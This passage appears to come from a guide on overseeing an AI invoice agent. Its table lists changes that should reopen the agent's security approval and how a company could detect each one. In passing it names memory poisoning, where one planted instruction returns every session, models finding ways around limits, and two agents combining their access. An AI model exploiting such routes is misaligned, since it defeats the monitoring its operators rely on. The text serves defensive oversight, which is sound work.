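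### Changes that should reopen the approval

New scripts, new sub-agents and a different order of work don't need another review if they stay inside the boundary. Other changes affect either the boundary or the reasons for accepting it. Shajari lists models, prompts, tools, memory, sub-agents and the surrounding software among the things that can change what an agent should be allowed to do. For the invoice agent, the list might look like this:

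| Change | Why the approval may no longer fit | How the company could notice |
|---|---|---|
| A new folder, address, tool or gateway operation | The agent can reach more | The gateway blocks it until someone approves it |
| A broader scope or cloud account behind an existing operation | The same request can do more | Software compares the account's permissions with the approved ones |
| A new definition for an approved tool | The tool may send data elsewhere or behave differently | Software compares definitions, where the operator publishes them |
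| A different model, including in a sub-agent | It may be easier to trick or better at finding ways around limits | The approval names exact versions |
| Memory that lasts between sessions | One planted instruction could return every time the agent starts | The setting appears in the configuration |
| A service shared with another agent | The two can combine their access | The owner of the service has to report new users |
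| A breach, a failed boundary test or monitoring that stops working | The boundary may not be where the reviewer thinks it is | An alert stops the agent |

These changes need different amounts of work. Shajari proposes recording which evidence each permission depends on, so that a change requires rechecking only the permissions it affects. For example, a new text-recognition program needn't require rechecking who releases payments. Software can also reduce the agent's permissions immediately when something looks wrong and restore them after a successful check, because both steps stay within the approved limit.

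Some changes happen entirely outside the agent, such as Shajari's examples of a failing security control and a company that becomes less willing to accept risk. For the invoice agent, the most important may be a change in the workload of the colleague who releases payments. If that person goes from checking 20 drafts a day to 400, the agent has the same permissions and stays inside the same boundary, but the check its low-risk class depends on has become much weaker. The gateway can count the drafts and raise an alert above an agreed number, if the reviewer set one.
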